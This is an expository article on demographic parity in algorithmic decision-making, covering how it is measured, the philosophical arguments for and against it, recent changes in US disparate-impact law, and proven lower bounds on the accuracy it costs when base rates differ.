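# Demographic Parity and Learned Fair Representations

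## What demographic parity requires and how to measure it

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people. A rule for admitting students, granting loans or shortlisting job applicants satisfies it if it selects the same share of every group, for example the same share of women as of men. Researchers also call it statistical parity, or independence, because knowing a person's group then gives no information about the decision. People defend and attack the requirement on both moral and legal grounds. Much of the dispute concerns groups that differ in how often their members have the quality the decision maker is looking for.

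A program trained on past records tends to reproduce the differences between groups in those records. Since 2013, a line of machine-learning research has tried to prevent this by changing the data. A trusted party trains an encoder, a function that converts each person's record into a new set of numbers called a representation. The representation should keep the information that helps prediction and hide which group the person belongs to. If it does, anyone can train a classifier on it and the decisions will treat the groups alike. Treating groups alike can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

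### A running example

Suppose 200 people apply for a training programme, 100 from a blue group and 100 from a green group. Among them, 50 blue applicants and 20 green applicants are qualified, meaning they would complete the course.

A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded facts about an applicant, the features X, and returns a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for "select" and 0 for "reject". The label Y is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one; for now, we assume the recorded labels are correct. The group attribute A is the applicant's group, blue or green. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is 1, here 50% for blue and 20% for green. Its selection rate is the share of its members the classifier selects. Changing the classifier can change a group's selection rate but not its base rate.

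Demographic parity is the equation

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green).

With more than two groups, the probability must be the same for each. The equation does not include the label Y, so an auditor can check parity without knowing who was qualified. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this as a reason for the criterion's popularity in practice, since trustworthy labels are scarce. They cite an investigation into whether Dutch students who received government grants were eligible for them, and an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for cases where profiling selects people for closer scrutiny.

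Both of those compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that requiring these shares to be equal is equivalent to demographic parity. If a rule selects every group at the same rate q, a group with N members out of a total of M receives qN of the qM places, so its share is N/M, the same as its share of the population. In their hypothetical example, a bank has 8,000 mortgage applications, 2,000 of them from young workers, and picks 30% of each age group for further review. Young workers then hold 600 of the 2,400 places, or a quarter, which is also their share of the applications.

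### The gap and the ratio

Few rules meet the equation exactly, so auditors need to measure how far a rule falls short. One measure, the parity gap, is the absolute difference between two groups' selection rates, which is 0 at parity. Another is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which is 1 at parity. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes both and traces the ratio to the American legal notion of disparate impact.

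| Selection rule | Blue selected | Green selected | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 50 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A moderate rule | 40 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Equal numbers | 35 | 35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A strict rule | 5 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| A lenient rule | 90 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

A perfectly accurate classifier would have the largest gap in the table, because its selection rates would equal the base rates.

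The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above that threshold. The test is a rule of thumb, and a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

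The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal hiring, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful. The EEOC plans to rescind them. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The article stresses that such dates are aspirations and that the statute behind disparate-impact claims would stay in force. The four-fifths ratio is also a common benchmark in computer science, regardless of the guidelines' legal status.

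The gap and the ratio can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. In the table, the strict rule has a gap of only 0.02 but fails the four-fifths test badly, while the lenient rule has a gap more than seven times as large and passes. The gap is how many more people per hundred get a place in one group than in the other, while the ratio compares a person's chances of getting a place in each group. When places are rare, a difference of two people per hundred can make one group's chances nearly double the other's.

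The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. The lenient rule rejects 10 blue applicants and 25 green ones, so a green applicant is two and a half times as likely to be rejected, although the ratio of selection rates, 0.83, looks acceptable. The gap between the groups' rates is 0.15 whether one counts selections or rejections. If an audit reports both selection rates, readers can calculate all of these figures.

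### One threshold, every threshold, every classifier

Most classifiers work in two steps. They compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a positive label, and then select everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. So parity may hold for the decisions without holding for the scores behind them. Suppose a score takes only four values, distributed among the applicants as follows.

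| Score | Blue applicants | Green applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule selects 40 people from each group, so the parity gap is zero. If the programme loses funding and raises the threshold to 0.7, it selects 30 blue applicants and 10 green ones. If it expands and lowers the threshold to 0.3, it selects 50 blue applicants and 70 green ones. The average score is 0.42 in both groups, so comparing averages would not have revealed these gaps. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) states as a proposition that a zero gap at one threshold, or equal average scores, is necessary but not sufficient for the scores to be independent of group.

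A decision maker can also reach equal rates at a single operating point by giving each group its own cut-off, which is called threshold adjustment. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) illustrates this with credit scores, where one shared cut-off fails parity and a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group restores it. In the example above, a programme with 60 places could keep the cut-off of 0.7 for blue applicants, which fills 30 places. The other 30 would go to the ten green applicants who score 0.9 and to twenty drawn by lot from the green applicants who score 0.6. Threshold adjustment leaves the scores as unequal as before, and it works only if the decision maker knows each applicant's group when deciding.

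A stronger requirement is that the scores have the same distribution in every group, so that the same share of blue and of green applicants scores above any given number. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this strong demographic parity. When it holds, any threshold shared by the groups satisfies demographic parity. To measure how far a score falls short, *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) averages the parity gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the table, the gap is 0.20 for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.12, though an audit at 0.5 alone would find no gap.

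The most demanding version applies to the data that the classifier receives. If Z denotes a person's representation, marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group, so that any set of values of Z is as common among blue applicants as among green ones. Every score f(Z) computed from the representation then has the same distribution in every group. The people who score above s are those whose Z lies in the set of values that f sends above s, and that set is equally common in both groups, so selection rates are equal at every threshold. This holds for any f, whether a simple sum or a large neural network, even if it was trained for a purpose nobody had in mind when the encoder was built. It does assume that the classifier receives only Z, so the guarantee no longer holds if a data user adds a column of addresses.

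The converse does not hold. A score can satisfy strong demographic parity even when the representation it uses has a different distribution in each group. Suppose a representation has two yes-or-no entries. For blue applicants the entries always match, with half having yes and yes and half no and no. For green applicants they always differ, with half having yes and no and half no and yes. Each entry is "yes" for half of each group, so a score based on the first entry has the same distribution in both groups and satisfies strong demographic parity. But a classifier that selects people whose entries match takes all the blue applicants and none of the green. Equal distributions for one score therefore don't guarantee parity for another classifier using the same data, and checking each column separately would not reveal the problem.

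### Why deleting the group attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means removing the group attribute from the data before training the classifier. This fails to produce parity when other features carry the same information. Kilbertus gives the example of names, from which a program can often infer a person's gender or ethnicity. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses postal codes as an example.

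Suppose the 200 applicants live in two districts. In the northern district, 60% of applicants are qualified, compared with 10% in the southern district. Within each district, blue and green applicants are equally likely to be qualified.

| District | Blue applicants (qualified) | Green applicants (qualified) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 (48) | 20 (12) | Select |
| South | 20 (2) | 80 (8) | Reject |
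| Total | 100 (50) | 100 (20) | |

A classifier that receives only the district and maximizes accuracy selects everyone in the north and rejects everyone in the south. It selects 80 blue applicants and 20 green ones. The gap is 0.60, double the difference between the base rates, even though the classifier never had access to anyone's group. Restoring the deleted group column would change none of its decisions, because within a district, group gives no further information about who is qualified.

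Deleting the district as well would help in this small case. But real records hold dozens or hundreds of features, many of them useful for prediction and weakly related to group, and these weak relations add up. Using the group attribute also does not have to produce a gap in selection rates, since threshold adjustment uses it to close one. Access to the attribute is therefore a separate issue from whether a classifier's selection rates are equal. Access matters legally because, under US law, a decision based explicitly on a protected attribute is disparate treatment.

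### Two criteria that use the label

Demographic parity constrains how many people a rule selects from each group, but not which people. A rule that selects 35 applicants from each group could choose 35 qualified blue applicants, all 20 qualified green ones, and 15 unqualified green ones. It could also choose at random within each group, or choose 35 qualified blue applicants and 35 unqualified green ones. The parity gap would be zero in all three cases. Two other criteria take the label into account, and both can conflict with parity when base rates differ.

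Equalized odds requires a classifier to select the same share of qualified people in each group (equal true-positive rates) and the same share of unqualified people in each group (equal false-positive rates). In the running example, a classifier would satisfy it by selecting 40 of the 50 qualified blue applicants and 16 of the 20 qualified green ones (80% of each), along with 5 of the 50 unqualified blue applicants and 8 of the 80 unqualified green ones (10% of each).

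Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% should have the outcome. If 20 blue and 10 green applicants receive that score, about 14 of the blue applicants and 7 of the green ones should be qualified.

### Sampling error

An auditor usually sees a limited number of decisions and wants to know how the rule behaves in general. Suppose that the moderate rule in the table above is at work, and that the auditor examines 20 decisions from each group. The rule selected 8 of the blue applicants and 6 of the green ones, which puts the estimated difference at 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. For two independent samples, the standard error of such a difference is

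√( 0.40 × 0.60 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20 ) = √0.0225 = 0.15.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.19 to 0.39. The evidence is compatible with a rule that favours blue applicants heavily, with exact parity, and with a rule that favours green applicants by a fair margin. The formula is rough for samples this small, and rougher when the rates are close to 0 or 1, though better intervals exist for those cases. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as much data. With the same rates, samples of 100 per group give an interval from −0.03 to 0.23, and samples of 2,000 per group give an interval from 0.07 to 0.13.

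The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the gap can be measured. With 2,000 blue decisions and 20 green ones, the interval still runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, and more blue records would hardly narrow it. This is common in practice because the groups an auditor worries about are often minorities.

Small samples also make fair rules look unfair. The parity gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction push it above zero and never cancel out. If a rule selects exactly 35% of each group in the long run, samples of 20 per group will show an average gap of about 0.12. The ratio is even less reliable, as the same rule would fall below the four-fifths line in about 59% of such samples. The audit just described fails with a ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more green applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.875, which passes. The EEOC guidelines make an exception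 for small numbers for this reason, and they also allow agencies to consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

No interval is needed if the question is what happened to those 40 people, because their selection rates are known to be 40% and 30%.

### Whose selection rates to compare

A group's selection rate depends on which of its members we count in the denominator. Suppose the programme serves a city with 1,000 blue and 2,000 green residents. One hundred people from each group apply, 60 blue and 30 green applicants pass a written test, and the programme fills its places by interviewing those who passed.

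| Population | Blue | Green | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who passed the test | 20 of 60 | 10 of 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Applicants | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Residents | 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.25 |

The interviewers can truthfully report perfect parity at their stage, because the test accounts for all of the difference between the groups. Over the whole process, a blue applicant was twice as likely as a green one to get a place. Among all residents, the green-to-blue ratio of selection rates is even lower because green residents applied less often, perhaps from lack of interest or perhaps because nobody advertised the programme in their part of the city. The difference between the two rates nearly vanishes, however, because so few residents of either group get a place.

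The EEOC guidelines start with applicants and the process as a whole, which they call the "bottom line". If the whole process shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. If it does not, the agencies will usually leave the components alone, so a test with unequal pass rates may go unexamined if a later stage offsets the difference. Parity at an early stage does not guarantee parity in the outcome. The bank in the mortgage example could review 30% of each age group and still lend mostly to the older one.

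Dividing a population into parts can even reverse the direction of a gap. Kilbertus gives the example of admissions to the University of California at Berkeley, which the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. Women had a lower admission rate than men across the whole university, but they had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. Adjusting for this made their rate slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus cautions that even if the admissions committees had nothing to correct, the comparison within departments may miss part of the problem, because women may have avoided certain departments that were hostile or lacked role models.

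## Deciding whether equal selection rates are the right requirement

In the running example, 50% of blue applicants and 20% of green ones are qualified. Whether the programme should still select both groups at the same rate depends largely on why these figures differ. The records may be wrong about who would complete the course. The records may also be accurate, and the gap may exist because green applicants went to worse schools. Or the cause may be harmless, such as many green applicants preferring another course and applying to this one as a fallback. Most arguments about demographic parity assume one of these explanations, often without stating it.

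### The case for parity

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss a lending example from Reuben Binns. A bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. One possible reason is that lenders were lenient with men who fell behind and strict with women. Equally reliable men and women would then have different credit histories, and a classifier trained on those histories would repeat the old favouritism. Parity is attractive here because it does not use the label. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it for this situation, where flawed or biased measurement has made the label untrustworthy.

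Binns's other possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, and the objection is to the circumstances behind them. Hertweck and colleagues trace both complaints to the idea that people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for. Women did not choose the lenders' double standard, and they may not have chosen the social arrangements that leave more of them raising children alone.

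A third argument does not depend on any past wrong. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a flood in which a program directs rescue drones to save as many lives as possible. Orange people live mostly in the dense city and green people mostly in the suburbs, where each drone saves fewer lives, so an orange person's chance of rescue might be ten times higher. The groups live apart only because people mildly and innocently prefer neighbours like themselves. The argument is that everyone equally deserves rescue and so should have the same chance of it. Hertweck and colleagues accept that a good policy would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved, and they consider this example less robust than the medical one described below.

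The flood example supports equal chances for individuals more clearly than equal rates for groups. An orange person in the suburbs has the same complaint as a green neighbour. A program could reach parity by rescuing nearly every green person in the city and still neglect the suburbs.

### Two assumptions about the data

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision maker cares about from the measurements available. For example, a college may want students who persevere but have only a survey score. The paper then describes two assumptions about how the qualities and measurements are related.

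The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the data reflect reality, so applicants' records differ by nearly as much as their real qualities do. A rule that treats people with similar records similarly will then do the same for people with similar real qualities. Under this assumption, imposing parity would be unfair because it would give different decisions to people who deserve the same one.

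The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large difference in the data comes from measurement. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a rule that treats groups alike adds little or no distortion between groups when it turns real qualities into decisions, which they call non-discrimination. As an example of biased measurement, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

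Nobody can observe the real qualities directly, so the choice between these assumptions is partly a matter of judgement, and both can be false. Suppose the records show 50 qualified blue applicants and 20 qualified green ones, but the truth is 40 and 30. Selecting 35 from each group as accurately as possible would reject 5 qualified blue applicants and admit 5 unqualified green ones, for 10 errors. Selecting 50 and 20, as the records suggest, would cause at least 20. If the truth were 45 and 25, parity would cause 20 errors and following the records would cause 10. So showing that the records are biased is not enough to justify parity on grounds of accuracy, because the size of the bias also matters.

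Friedler and colleagues also allow a looser reading of "we're all equal", in which groups do differ but the decision maker treats them as equal because the causes were outside people's control. They count both readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that the moral reasons are different. A decision maker who corrects a faulty test is trying to find the people who are qualified now, while one who compensates for bad schools knowingly selects some people who are not qualified now.

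### When an unjust cause is not enough

To distinguish these reasons, Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people have at birth. Schools, families, money and choices turn potential into ability, which tests then measure. This suggests requiring parity if and only if the groups began with equal potential and either the measurements are biased or injustice affected how people's abilities developed.

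Applying the rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that arise from natural talent, provided that social class does not shape them and the institutions involved benefit the worst off as much as possible. Some philosophers think it is not unjust for parents to read to their children at bedtime, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. People who agree on every fact about the applicants could therefore still disagree about whether to require parity.

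Hertweck and colleagues argue that demographic parity fails even when everyone agrees that injustice caused the difference between groups. In their example, pollution causes a severe disorder in unborn children. Discrimination has kept green mothers poor and living near the factories, so more green children are at risk. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. Doctors following the test treat more green patients than orange ones. Equalizing the rates would mean withholding the therapy from someone who needs it or giving it, and the migraines it causes, to someone who does not, which no patient has reason to want.

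The example is convincing partly because the therapy is worthless to anyone who doesn't need it and there is enough for everyone who does. Places on a training programme are different, since an unqualified applicant may still want one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many supposed benefits can do harm, such as admission to a university course that is too demanding. How far this applies to the training programme depends on what happens to people who drop out. Being selected may not have helped them if they leave with debts, but it may have if the course is free and completing half of it is still useful.

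### Selecting the wrong people at the right rate

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give three examples of rules that satisfy parity but choose people badly or unfairly:

- An organization wants talented people and recruits economics students from two cultures at equal rates. In the majority culture the most talented students go into finance, but in the minority culture they go into science and engineering. The organization recruits the wrong minority students because it ignores group membership.
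- A firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify excluding the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a milder version, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes little care to invite the best ones.
- An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people in one group who are likely to want the product and people in the other who are not. Exposure is equal, but very few people in the second group respond.

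Friedler and colleagues answer the interview example by counting only the final decision. If the firm interviews minority candidates and hires none, its hiring rates will be unequal. This test does not catch a firm that hires unqualified people on purpose, because its hiring rates would be equal.

*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) replies more broadly that a decision maker should choose the most useful selection that satisfies parity, which excludes random or careless choices. But part of the problem remains when base rates differ. If the training programme takes 35 people from each group and chooses as well as possible, all 35 blue trainees will finish, but only 20 of the 35 green trainees (57%) will. A later manager could cite those figures against green applicants even though nobody had acted in bad faith. This danger is smaller if the recorded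 base rates were wrong, or if the programme gives weaker trainees enough help to finish.

Dwork and colleagues prefer to require similar treatment for similar people. They assume a public measure of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This rule guarantees roughly equal selection rates when the groups are similar on that measure, but not when they are far apart.

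The same paper includes a method, called "fair affirmative action", for imposing parity when groups are far apart. It matches members of one group with members of the other as closely as possible and treats each person as their matches are treated. Similar people within a group still receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues connect this method with the view that existing measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. They reject parity as a definition of fairness but accept that a decision maker may have reasons to impose it.

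### The perfect predictor

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. They argue that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it matches the actual outcomes. They propose equalized odds instead, which always permits a perfect predictor.

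The objection depends on whether the recorded label matches the true outcome, because a classifier that predicts the label perfectly also reproduces every mistake in it. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the measurement of the target may be unreliable or biased. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) also limits the objection to cases where the difference between the groups is "unobjectionable".

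If poor schooling caused the difference, a perfect prediction would still identify who would finish the course as it is now taught. It would not settle whether the programme should reserve its places for those people or change the course so that more people could finish. But the objection is right that unequal selection rates do not prove a classifier is faulty, and that imposing parity on an accurate classifier makes it less accurate.

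### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that a fair predictor can fail parity even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| Room | Coins | Predicted heads | Actual heads |
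|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| B | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

In Hedden's example, half the people in each of two rooms have coins that land heads, but a predictor predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Its error rates also differ between the rooms. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, since it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person. Of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, the example leaves only calibration by group as a possible requirement of fairness.

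Hedden acknowledges that rooms differ from races or sexes because they have no history of oppression and don't affect how anyone's coin lands. But he needs only one case to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness, and he allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. He also separates predictions from decisions. When a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, he suggests changing the social conditions behind the prediction or how people act on it, perhaps with a different threshold for each group. Someone who wants parity in lending or hiring decisions could therefore accept much of his argument.

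Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's coin example is unlike most predictions about people. A forecaster can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin many times, but has to estimate a person's risk of cancer from the average for similar people, because no one's life can be repeated. Viganò and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh that claim, but such predictions may then have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including some of the criteria Hedden rejects.

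The reply shows that the coin example leaves the question open for predictions of this kind. It does not show that parity is one of the further conditions, and Viganò and colleagues give equalized odds as a possible example. Hedden's second version of his argument starts with any calibrated algorithm for predicting something like loan default, then assigns the people to rooms at random. Such an algorithm could learn from other people's data, so the contrast between people and coins does not obviously answer this version. But the groups in random rooms differ only by chance, while people disagree about why real groups differ.

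### Equal rates among comparable people

Conditional parity requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike on some permitted factor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the formal definition. With L for the permitted factor, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = green)

for every value l. Suppose a university has two departments and treats the choice of department as a permitted factor.

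| Department | Blue applicants (admitted) | Green applicants (admitted) | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 300 (180) | 100 (60) | 60% for both groups |
| History | 100 (20) | 300 (60) | 20% for both groups |
| Total | 400 (200) | 400 (120) | 50% blue, 30% green |

Admissions satisfy conditional parity but have an overall parity gap of 0.20. To close the gap without changing the number of places in either department, the university would have to admit 160 people from each group. Even if the history department gave all 80 of its places to green applicants, the chemistry department would have to admit 80% of its green applicants and only 53% of its blue ones.

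The university could also move 80 places from chemistry to history. Each department would then have 160 places for 400 applicants and could admit 40% of each group, which satisfies both parity and conditional parity. The gap in the table arises because green applicants prefer history and the university gave history fewer places. Treating department as a permitted factor accepts both facts as given. That may be reasonable if chemistry graduates are in short supply, but less so if the university allocates places this way out of habit.

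Almost any gap can disappear if the list of permitted factors is long enough. The classifier in the two-district example selects 80% of blue applicants and 20% of green ones, but it satisfies conditional parity if district is a permitted factor, because it treats everyone within a district alike. With no permitted factors, conditional parity is the same as demographic parity.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose choosing the factors by the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. This explains why ability might be a permitted factor when sex is not, but people can still disagree about which features justify inequality. Someone who thinks accurate prediction is enough would permit the use of a borrower's repayment history, while a luck egalitarian would object if that history reflects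 the cost of raising children alone.

Statistics cannot settle this disagreement. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with different causes. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial activity with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay. The joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is the same in both situations, so no test based only on these can tell them apart. To do that, an auditor has to know what the features mean and how they affect repayment.

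### Disparate-impact law

US employment law is closer to conditional parity than to demographic parity. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, a worker can challenge a particular practice that causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative with less impact. A gap in selection rates therefore starts an inquiry in which job-related qualifications act roughly as the permitted factors.

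Title VII does not require employers to give a group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in their workforce. It also prohibits them from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot lawfully adjust thresholds on such a test to reach parity between these groups, although it can look for a different test that predicts performance equally well and has a smaller gap between groups. Some companies go further than the law requires. Hertweck and colleagues cite research finding that vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths rule of thumb as a hard constraint.

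Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and began a review of existing regulations and pending cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the school intended to discriminate, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

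The EEOC has gone beyond its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. Colvin (2026) reported on October 8 that the agency had ended its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history (*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which it now considers inconsistent with Title VII (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). And it has voted to propose that employers no longer report workforce demographics (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without those reports, regulators would find it harder to notice gaps.

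Neither an executive order nor an agency can repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII in court. An employer that stops measuring its selection rates therefore still runs a legal risk. Using race or sex in individual decisions to make the rates equal is also legally risky, because it may be disparate treatment.

### Questions to answer before requiring parity

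1. What does selection do for the person selected? Parity makes more sense for a benefit that everyone wants than for a treatment that harms people who don't need it.
2. Does the recorded label measure the true outcome equally well in each group? If not, the decision maker needs an estimate of the error, since a small one may not justify fully equal rates.
3. If a real difference remains, what caused it, and does that cause give people a claim to this particular benefit? The answer may favour a different remedy, such as preparatory teaching before the programme selects anyone.
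4. Which factors may justify unequal rates, and who controls them? A university that permits differences by department should also be ready to defend how it divides places among departments.
5. Who would gain or lose a place under equal rates, and what would happen to them afterwards? The training programme should know whether it can help the 15 unqualified green trainees to finish before it admits them.
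6. Is the method lawful for this decision and this group attribute? Changing a test, changing the number of places and setting separate cut-offs can all reduce the same gap, but the law may treat them differently.

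## Calculating the error that parity forces when base rates differ

Toon Calders and colleagues noticed in 2009 that every method they studied lost some accuracy in making decisions less dependent on group. Hardt and colleagues objected that parity excludes the perfect predictor, but neither team calculated how large the loss must be. Several teams did so between 2017 and 2022, first with a simple lower bound and then with exact formulas. In all of this work, an error is a decision that differs from the recorded label, even if the label is wrong.

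### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate is the share of its members whom the classifier gets wrong, either by selecting an unqualified person or by rejecting a qualified one. With b₀ and b₁ for the base rates and e₀ and e₁ for the error rates, the theorem is

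e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

The proof is short. Suppose a classifier selects a share q of a group whose base rate is b. If q is less than b, there are not enough places for all the qualified people, so the classifier rejects at least a share b − q of the group wrongly. If q is greater than b, there are not enough qualified people for all the places, so it selects at least a share q − b wrongly. In both cases the group's error rate is at least |b − q|. Under parity, q is the same for both groups, so

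e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − q| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

The last step is the triangle inequality: going from b₀ to b₁ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly.

In the running example the base rates are 50% and 20%, so the bound is 0.30. A programme that selects 35 people from each group must reject at least 15 qualified blue applicants and accept at least 15 unqualified green ones, so the error rate is at least 0.15 in each group. The lowest possible error rates are 0.30 for blue and 0 for green if it selects 20 from each group, and 0 and 0.30 if it selects 50. The minimum total error is higher when the programme selects fewer than 20 or more than 50 from each group. For example, selecting 60 from each forces error rates of at least 0.10 for blue and 0.40 for green.

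At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more, here 0.15. The proof uses only selection rates and base rates, so more data or computing power cannot lower this bound. In a longer version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) extend the result to more than two groups, where solving a linear program gives the bound.

If a classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the same argument passes through two selection rates, q₀ and q₁, instead of one. The distance between them is the parity gap, so

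e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − parity gap.

A rule that selects 40 blue applicants and 30 green ones has a selection-rate gap of 0.10, so its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.20. It reaches this minimum if its only errors are rejecting 10 qualified blue applicants and accepting 10 unqualified green ones.

The bound for representations replaces the parity gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of the representation Z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A classifier that uses only Z selects the people whose Z lies in some set, and the probability of that set differs between the groups by at most the total variation distance. Its parity gap is therefore at most that distance, and its summed error is at least the base-rate difference minus that distance. If the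 distance were 0.05 in the running example, every data user's classifier would have a summed error of at least 0.25.

A data producer can calculate this version of the bound before anyone trains a classifier, but it may be much weaker than the bound for a particular classifier. In the earlier example, where two yes-or-no entries always match for blue applicants and never match for green ones, the total variation distance is 1, so this version gives no information. A classifier that uses only the first entry still satisfies parity and has a summed error of at least 0.30.

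### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the errors that follow from selecting the wrong number of people. A programme that admits applicants by tossing a coin satisfies parity, but half its decisions in each group are wrong, so its summed error is 1.00 rather than 0.30. Any real classifier also makes mistakes because the features don't fully determine the label, and it would make many of these without a parity requirement. The increase in error from imposing parity is therefore the error with the requirement minus the error without it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, measures the loss of accuracy as baseline accuracy minus constrained accuracy.

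In their experiment, Zhao and Gordon used the Adult dataset, which contains records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so under exact parity the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network with and without an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's representation. They also varied how much weight the training gave to defeating the adversary.

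| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Lower bound on summed error | Actual summed error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
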